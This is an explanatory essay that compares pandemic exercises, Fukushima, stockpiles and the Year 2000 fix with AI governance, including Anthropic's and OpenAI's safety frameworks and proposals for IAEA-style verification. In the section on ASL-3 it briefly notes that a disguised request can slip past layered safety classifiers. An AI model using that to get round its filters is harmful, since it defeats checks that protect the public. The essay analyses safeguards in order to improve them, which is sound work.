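A plan usually starts with triggers, which are events that set off a response, such as the first confirmed case in a country. Without them, officials may spend the first days of an emergency arguing about whether it has begun. The plan then assigns roles, so that everyone knows who can cancel routine operations or close schools. It also covers stocks of supplies, such as masks and antiviral drugs, that nobody could buy fast enough in a crisis.

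Spare capacity, which health planners call surge capacity, is harder to arrange because it consists mostly of trained people and working equipment. *Module 1*, the first report of Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry (Hallett, 2024), describes a programme that England set up during the West African Ebola epidemic, which included four treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. Eight beds are enough for a few infected travellers but not for an epidemic. Scientists can also prepare by designing studies in advance and starting them when an outbreak begins. From 2009 to January 2020, the British government committed only about £380,000 a year to such studies.

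Rehearsals show whether the rest of the plan works. In a table-top exercise, people sit together and talk through a scenario, while in a command-post exercise they stay at their usual desks and respond to invented events by phone and email. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* cites a survey in which 42 of 104 countries had tested their flu plans in the previous five years, mostly with table-top exercises.

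Exercise organisers decide beforehand what to test. For a 2007 flu exercise in New Zealand, they set 17 objectives and 68 performance indicators, according to the *Report on Exercise Cruickshank*. Afterwards, evaluators write an after-action report on what went wrong, and managers should give each recommendation an owner and a deadline. A paper from the National Academies notes that the United States has no standard method for these reviews, and that fear of legal liability can make them less frank.

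### What Exercise Cygnus found

Britain held a major pandemic rehearsal, Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) reports that more than 950 people took part over three days, including ministers, health officials, local emergency planners and staff from six prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived.

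The evaluators thought the command structure was sound but concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The 2011 national flu strategy referred to organisations that no longer existed. Some participants had no written plan and relied on colleagues who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care providers could cope.

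This was a clear diagnosis, and the government had more than three years to act on it before COVID-19 arrived.

### Recommendations left undone

Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons. In 2020 the UK government's *Annex A* stated that the government had accepted all of them and that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published a table that officials had used to track the lessons in June 2020. Hallett reports that 14 were still incomplete, which can be consistent with *Annex A* because officials can take an action forward without finishing it.

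Officials had drafted an emergency law and done some work on managing large numbers of deaths. They had not finished the plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, or updated the 2011 strategy. *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry* (Ford, 2026) reports the inquiry's finding that poor local planning contributed to the pandemic's devastating effect on adult care.

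The work stalled gradually. A committee of ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017 and never met again. The board that was meant to act on the lessons did not meet for a year from November 2018, largely because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

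Two former ministers argued that the EU preparations had helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about the supply of medicines. They had an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, since extra staff and knowledge of supply chains are useful in almost any emergency.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, was more relevant to COVID-19 because it simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases. Officials did even less to follow it up. Its 12 actions included planning how to expand testing, studying South Korea's response to MERS, and comparing compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation, but officials did not assign them to anyone. The study of South Korea's response never appeared, and the association that represents local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

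### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a similar series of exercises in 2019. According to a City of Chicago presentation (2019), the series began with a table-top exercise in January and ended in August with a four-day functional exercise, in which agencies practised the response itself. In the scenario, H7N9, a real bird flu strain, had begun to spread easily between people. The pandemic started in China and tourists carried it abroad, according to HuffPost. By the 47th day, officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. A draft report that October put the simulated death toll at 586,000.

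Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge of what. HHS did not have enough money set aside for a severe pandemic, and manufacturers could not have met the sudden demand for medical supplies. All of these problems reappeared in 2020.

The New York Times reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons from Crimson Contagion. The White House pointed to a September 2019 executive order on improving flu vaccines, which could not have helped against a coronavirus. But officials had far less time than their British counterparts. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case. No government could have rebuilt its supply of protective equipment in the five months after the August exercise.

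The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that experts had been warning about gaps in planning for decades. But GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) notes that four departments had developed a range of plans for biological emergencies.

### Planning for the last threat

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Preparing for flu first was sensible, because it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But only one of the five major outbreaks since 2000 in Hallett's list was flu, and the others were SARS, MERS, Ebola and COVID-19.

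Even a perfect response to Cygnus would have left a large gap. The scenario began with the virus already widespread, so nobody practised stopping it. No British exercise before 2020 tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Public Health England had planned to trace the contacts of a few hundred people at most. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, covering the inquiry's seventh report, describes the result: scientists developed a reliable test in January 2020, but a shortage of coordinated laboratory capacity halted widespread community testing by March.

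South Korea and Taiwan did much better at first. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak, and afterwards built isolation rooms and a network of laboratories that could quickly expand testing. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS. Like Britain, both countries had prepared for the last threat they faced, but that threat was a coronavirus rather than the swine flu of 2009. Hallett thinks the swine flu was so mild that it gave the British government a false sense of security.

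Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that, in the inquiry's view, ministers found it harder to see the danger because of a widespread belief in Britain's readiness and "misleading assurances" from the health department. According to one model, a lockdown a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave.

Hallett recommended planning for a wider range of diseases and holding a national exercise at least every three years. The UK government has followed part of this advice. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) carries a ministerial statement on Exercise Pegasus, held that autumn. The exercise involved an invented enterovirus, from a family of viruses that can cause meningitis and paralysis, and participants had to try to contain the disease as well as treat it. The government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*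 replaced the 2011 flu strategy in 2026. The government planned to publish the full Pegasus report in winter 2026, about a year after the main exercise, although Hallett had recommended publishing within three months.

### Fukushima and the size of the wave

Japan's nuclear planners anticipated a tsunami but underestimated its size. By 2011, TEPCO had protected its coastal Fukushima Daiichi power station against a tsunami of about 6 metres. The wave that hit on 11 March was roughly 14 metres high. It flooded the backup power equipment, and three reactors melted down.

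TEPCO had some warning. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres if a large earthquake struck a stretch of the sea floor where none had been recorded. Managers doubted the assumption and asked a professional society to study it. TEPCO told the regulator about the figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

The emergency plans had similar limits. They provided for evacuation up to 8 to 10 km from the plant, but the government extended the evacuation to 20 km within a day of its first order, and some residents had to move several times. Officials were supposed to direct the response from a centre about 5 km from the plant, but they had to abandon it because the earthquake had cut its power and communications and it had no filters to keep out radioactive dust.

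Rehearsals could have exposed some of these problems. In 2010 Niigata, another region with a nuclear plant, planned a drill that combined an earthquake with a reactor accident, according to Yoichi Funabashi and Koichi Kitazawa, who led an independent investigation. The national regulator advised that this would alarm residents for no reason, so the region practised for heavy snow instead.

Preparation for larger events did help in other cases. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but its builders had put it on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. At Fukushima, TEPCO had opened an earthquake-resistant emergency building only eight months before the accident, after a 2007 earthquake damaged the offices at another of its plants. Staff ran the whole response from that building.

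### Stocks that lapse

Britain had a stockpile of protective equipment for a flu pandemic, but Hallett writes in her introduction to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* that it was "in a perilous condition" when COVID-19 arrived, short of vital items and full of expired ones. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE* (2026) adds that nobody had set it up to supply social care. The government then had to buy equipment during a worldwide shortage, and almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion it spent on protective equipment was wasted.

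Governments let emergency stocks lapse because they pay for them every year and rarely need them. Suppose a stock worth £500 million keeps for five years, so replacing it on time costs an average of £100 million a year. If a pandemic comes once in 30 years, the government spends £3 billion, mostly on supplies it throws away unused. In any given year, a minister could save £100 million by not replacing what had expired, and would probably get away with it.

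Even so, £3 billion is much less than £10 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for stockpiling, because no affordable stock would have lasted the whole pandemic and the government would still have had to buy in a hurry. But a larger stock in good condition would have given it more time to choose suppliers.

### Did better-prepared countries lose fewer people?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, two months before the first known COVID-19 cases. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, such as whether it had a published pandemic plan and had tested it recently. The average score was 40 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth, and New Zealand, which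 had very few deaths in the first two years of the pandemic, was 35th.

Several studies in 2020 compared these scores with reported cases and deaths. Some found no useful relationship, and one by Tess Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had more deaths.

Differences in age and reporting distorted these comparisons of countries' preparedness scores with their COVID-19 deaths. Countries with high scores tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones. These countries also test more and register deaths more reliably. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that preparation halves the share of people who catch the virus, from 40% to 20%. The prepared country has an older population, so 1% of infections are fatal, and it counts 90% of deaths. The unprepared country has a younger population, so 0.2% of infections are fatal,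 and it counts 25% of deaths. The prepared country would then report 180 deaths per 100,000 people, and the unprepared country would report 20.

| Deaths per million people | Prepared, older country | Unprepared, younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,800 | 200 |
| Actual | 2,000 | 800 |
| Actual, if both had the older population | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The reported figures make the prepared country look nine times worse, although its preparations halved the risk for a person of any given age.

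In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems. To include uncounted deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period. They then compared each country's total with the number expected from its age structure. Once they had also allowed for income, countries with higher scores had fewer deaths.

This result is encouraging but not conclusive. It depended on one set of estimates and disappeared when the team used those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Several members of the team had also worked on the index. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries had made similar corrections and found no clear link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths, though it did find fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another.

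The apparent harm from preparation was therefore probably a statistical artifact, but whether preparation helped remains uncertain. The index measured what countries had but could not measure whether leaders would use it. The United States scored very well on laboratories and plans but was near the bottom for access to health care, a weakness that its overall rank did not show.

### When nothing happens

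Organisations did the work to fix the Year 2000 computer problem and little went wrong, the opposite of how most pandemic planning turned out. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 they would calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 00 − 60, or −60. The US Commerce Department estimated that American organisations would spend about $100 billion on the problem. Afterwards, many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

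The year-2000 computer fault was certainly real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of cash registers that crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000. Engineers found and repaired many faults by setting a system's clock forward, a kind of test that pandemic planners don't have. Some failures still got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

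The best evidence that the effort was excessive is that Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States, yet had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

Defenders of the effort reply that these countries depended less on computers, or benefited from work that others had paid for. When an American company corrected its software, customers in Italy got the corrected version too. This explains part of the difference, but South Korea used computers widely, and many small American businesses also did nothing and suffered little harm.

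The two sides are partly talking about different systems. Fixing a program in advance makes sense if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that it will fail, L the loss if it fails before anyone repairs it, and C the cost of checking and fixing it beforehand. Suppose that p is 20% and C is £20,000. For a payroll system whose failure would cost £1 million, the expected loss is £200,000, so the work is well worth doing. For a program that prints parking permits, with a possible loss of £5,000, the expected loss is only £1,000, and it is better to wait. The low-spending countries are good evidence that organisations checked too many programs of the second sort. They are much weaker evidence about banks and power grids, which even late starters generally tried to repair. The Sheffield screening program needed fixing in advance, and the staff there took more than four months to notice that it was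 wrong.

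## What has AI governance taken from these cases, and does it fit?

AI developers usually find out what a model can do only after training it. They cannot check their next model in advance, as engineers could check for the year-2000 fault by setting a computer's clock forward. To prepare anyway, companies and governments have borrowed graded safety levels from microbiology and voluntary pauses from genetic engineering, and many people have proposed an inspectorate like the one that checks nuclear material.

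### Biosafety levels for software

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 was for systems that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels. It also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group.

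In microbiology, a biosafety level describes the laboratory and a risk group describes the microbe. WHO found that people were treating the two as a single scale. Anthropic similarly at first used "AI Safety Level" (ASL) for both a model and its safeguards. Since October 2024, it has used "capability threshold" for what a model can do and "ASL" for a set of safeguards.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets this threshold at models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The company promises to keep protections at least as strong as the original ASL-3 protections. These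 include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), looser filters for vetted users only, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Most of these measures guard against theft and misuse, so they resemble biosecurity more than biosafety. Layering them, like putting two air filters in a row, multiplies the protection only if the layers fail independently. A disguised request that gets past one classifier may well get past the next, since both process the same text.

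Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The main changes were these:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Defined the levels and promised a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separated capability thresholds from safeguards; full evaluations every six months instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
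| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional promise; added public risk reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research |

Version 2.2 relaxed the standard about a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the weights. That argument is reasonable, but a standard is less convincing when a company relaxes it just before having to meet it.

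The February 2026 change was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Szilard faced the same problem in 1939, when fission research could be kept secret only if every capable laboratory agreed.

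Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has the lead, or if there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have good safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither situation is likely to arise often. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Evidence about every rival's safeguards would also be hard to get.

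Anthropic also stopped listing the controls it would need at future levels, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is under control. WHO made a similar change in 2020, when it replaced numbered laboratory levels with risk assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong, and WHO's approach has the same drawback.

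### OpenAI's version

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. It is more like a set of biosafety levels than an emergency plan. The 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

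OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and OpenAI's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It wrote that exception ten months before Anthropic made its own promises depend partly on competitors.

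### The pauses and limits of late 2026

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI made announcements about the pace of AI development, and Britain proposed an international agreement.

| Announcement | What it commits its author to | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
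| Anthropic's training delay | Starting to train its next model in January instead of November | No outside body has to confirm it |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Not using each new frontier model for research on improving later models for 14 days, as an experiment | No outside body has to confirm it |
| OpenAI's shared limits | No fixed limit; OpenAI wants all leading companies to agree on some | Nobody yet |
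| Britain's Manchester Compact | Seeking an agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 | Nobody yet, though the compact would include independent checks |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. This may let outsiders see some of what the company does. He wants a law to require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier.

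The 1974 moratorium stopped certain experiments in every laboratory for seven months, whereas Anthropic is delaying one of its own training runs by about six weeks. Under the break-even test, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects that include alignment, the work of making a model's goals match what people intend. This makes the delay more likely to reduce risk than waiting alone would be.

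Critics want a much longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes for a group of AI forecasters who call Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but think it does not go far enough. They believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so they think the slowdown would require an agreement with China. They want companies to pause as soon as possible. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

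They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei has to assume that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A few extra weeks of good work on each model may help a lot if that is true, but will achieve very little if the problem needs years of basic research.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that this process would run through six more generations of models. The waits would then add up to

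6 × 14 = 84 days

at most, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Over six generations, that would be 360 to 540 days.

OpenAI's proposal is broader but less definite. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows.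 Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because having to demonstrate safeguards could hold a company back, but only if someone outside the company judged the demonstration.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

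(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models score lower. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it doesn't directly measure danger.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Who does the checking and what they are allowed to see will determine whether it resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty or only a statement of good intentions.

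### Taking the IAEA apart

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need an international body like the IAEA. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that many discuss the IAEA as a model, but that most also stress its limitations. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies dominate it, and governments do not agree about its risks the way they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

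These are objections to copying the whole agency. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead examined 24 of the agency's tools one at a time. The criteria were how technically complex an AI version would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it and how long it would take. Three examples show the range:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's rating |
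|---|---|---|
| Database of public information about nuclear activities | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Company reports on incidents, audits and computing use | Medium: companies already publish some of this, but must be willing to do more |
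| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low for now: it needs a body with the power to demand it |

The tools that are easiest to copy also verify the least. A public database can show that a company has built a data centre, but not what the company trained there. Public information can still matter a great deal. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work, and IAEA inspectors then found violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes this in one of its five case studies of security agreements. In another, defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to detect.

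This is an argument for protecting AI company employees who speak up. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports of violations and bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns in public. Such protection requires few resources and no treaty, but it depends on someone inside the company noticing the problem.

Surprise inspections are harder to arrange, but there is a precedent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Wasil and colleagues describe as modelled on the IAEA, can begin an inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, and the state cannot refuse. So governments have applied the nuclear model to a second technology, although chemicals, like plutonium, are physical. Syria used chemical weapons despite being a member of the organisation.

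Inspectors can also learn things that the inspected party has good reason to hide. The United States rejected a plan for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information. An AI company would worry at least as much, since an inspector who sees how it trains a model might learn its most valuable secrets. Krawec's hardware list addresses part of this problem because it is confidential, like states' declarations to the IAEA.

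An AI agency would also have to update its rules quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, updates its control lists by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking changes. Under the same rule, one reluctant government could make an AI list obsolete within a year or so.

Countries would need some reward for joining an AI agency. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology and reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear programmes. An AI agency might offer safe AI systems and similar board seats. But Hatz reports that other researchers draw a warning from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on exports of advanced chips. China could easily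 see that combination the same way. The two governments have at least taken a first step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

### Can chips stand in for plutonium?

A trained model, unlike plutonium, is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Several researchers Hatz reviewed therefore propose controlling the advanced chips needed to train the largest models. Chips are physical, and only a few firms can make the best ones. One of these researchers, Mauricio Baker, argues that if governments focus on hardware and prepare in time, verification may become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved.

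Counting chips would not be enough, though. When a state diverts plutonium, an inventory can show that some is missing, but a company could use its chips to train a forbidden model for three months and still have all of them at the end. Inspectors would need to know what the chips had been computing. Researchers have proposed tamper-proof devices inside the chips and cryptographic records of their work, either of which might provide that information.

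The amount that matters also changes over time. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, and new software will not reduce it. Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 300,000 chips for three months, and that better methods cut the number needed to a third each year. The number would fall as follows:

| Years from now | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 |
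| 3 | about 11,000 |
| 5 | about 1,200 |

A site with 300,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs a huge building and a great deal of power, but one with 1,200 is much easier to conceal, and chips give off no radiation that would reveal them. The 300,000 figure is invented, and faster chips would lower the numbers further. Still, the calculation suggests that chip controls could gain several years but would have to become steadily more intrusive to keep working.

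Controls on large training sites would do little about models that already exist. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so these controls come too late once someone has published or stolen the weights. Hatz notes that this danger has no direct nuclear parallel. It is the main reason that securing the weights matters so much and that ASL-3 covers theft as well as misuse.

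### Grading, and who does it

Biologists in different countries agree on the risk group for most microbes because they have records of how many people each one infects and kills. AI has no such scale, so Anthropic's thresholds and OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe similar dangers in different words, with no record of past catastrophes to calibrate them. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

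The current definition of that threshold shows how much judgement it takes. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Alternatively, the threshold is crossed if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. To explain doubling, Anthropic imagines a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold. Together they have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale. Twice that progress means fitting two such years into one:

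9 × 9 = 81

In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research enormously but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace unchanged. That fits its aim of detecting runaway self-improvement. But a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and its progress could jump if the other factors eased.

Risk groups are not purely objective either, and specialists still disagree about which precautions a given microbe needs. A rough shared scale for AI models would be useful even if it were sometimes wrong, because a government that wants to compare two companies' models now has to translate between the companies' own scales.

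The companies also apply these systems to themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust receive their decision, and must approve it if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. Full outside review is compulsory only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report also leaves out important information. People inside Anthropic judge whether both conditions are met, although the trust can request a review at any time. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

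Self-assessment has some value. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed several of its own lapses, including evaluations that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The incomplete tests matter more than the delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders had little means of checking that judgment. Canada's laboratories also report their own accidents, but government inspectors compare those reports with the laboratories' internal logs.

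University biosafety committees have a similar conflict of interest, but American laboratories also need federal permission to work with the most dangerous microbes. Some works in Hatz's review recommend an equivalent for AI, based on the regulation of nuclear power. Developers would have to show an outside regulator that risks were below a set level, report incidents and accept liability for harm. These proposals fit better than an AI version of the IAEA because a national regulator can demand access without a foreign government's consent, although they would not bind companies abroad.

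### What can change between checks

A laboratory can classify a microbe once and expect the classification to last for years. But a model's abilities can change after testing, when users give it new tools or its developer trains it further, and a more capable model may follow within months. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In an example it gives, the effective scale of AI would triple in six months at the normal pace and grow ninefold at double that pace, although that wouldn't make models nine times as dangerous.

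The IAEA bases the time it allows for detecting a loss of nuclear material on how quickly a state could turn that material into a weapon. By the same reasoning, AI developers should test more often as progress speeds up. Anthropic instead lengthened the interval between full evaluations in 2024 because staff were rushing them, and two careful tests a year may well be better than four poor ones. It has since partly closed the gap, as it must now publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. However, the 30 days begin only when the company recognises the danger.

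### How much a few famous cases can prove

All these comparisons rest on very few cases. Suppose researchers found five pauses similar enough to an AI pause to be worth comparing, and three of them had worked. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to show whether such pauses usually work.

The cases are not a random sample either. Grace, for example, studied Asilomar and Szilard because they looked like early efforts to prepare for a distant danger. Suppose that half of all scientific pauses hold, but that historians write about 80% of those that hold and only 20% of those that quietly collapse. The published record would then show a success rate of

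(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

or 80%. With accidents the bias can run the other way, because a reactor that melts down is famous and one that someone shut down in time is not.

Nobody can know what would have happened without a given precaution. Germany might still have failed to build a bomb if physicists had never tried to keep fission secret. Hatz reports that the researchers themselves raise these problems. Hatz also reports that the nuclear period they find most relevant has changed as AI has developed. Earlier studies often focused on the 1940s, while more recent ones focus on later treaties and agencies.

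Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match, since it can supply concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas. Warnings need the least evidence, because a single case is enough to show that a method can fail but not that it is reliable. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose study Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its wartime security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build powerful systems, trusting that secrecy will give them a long enough lead to do it then.
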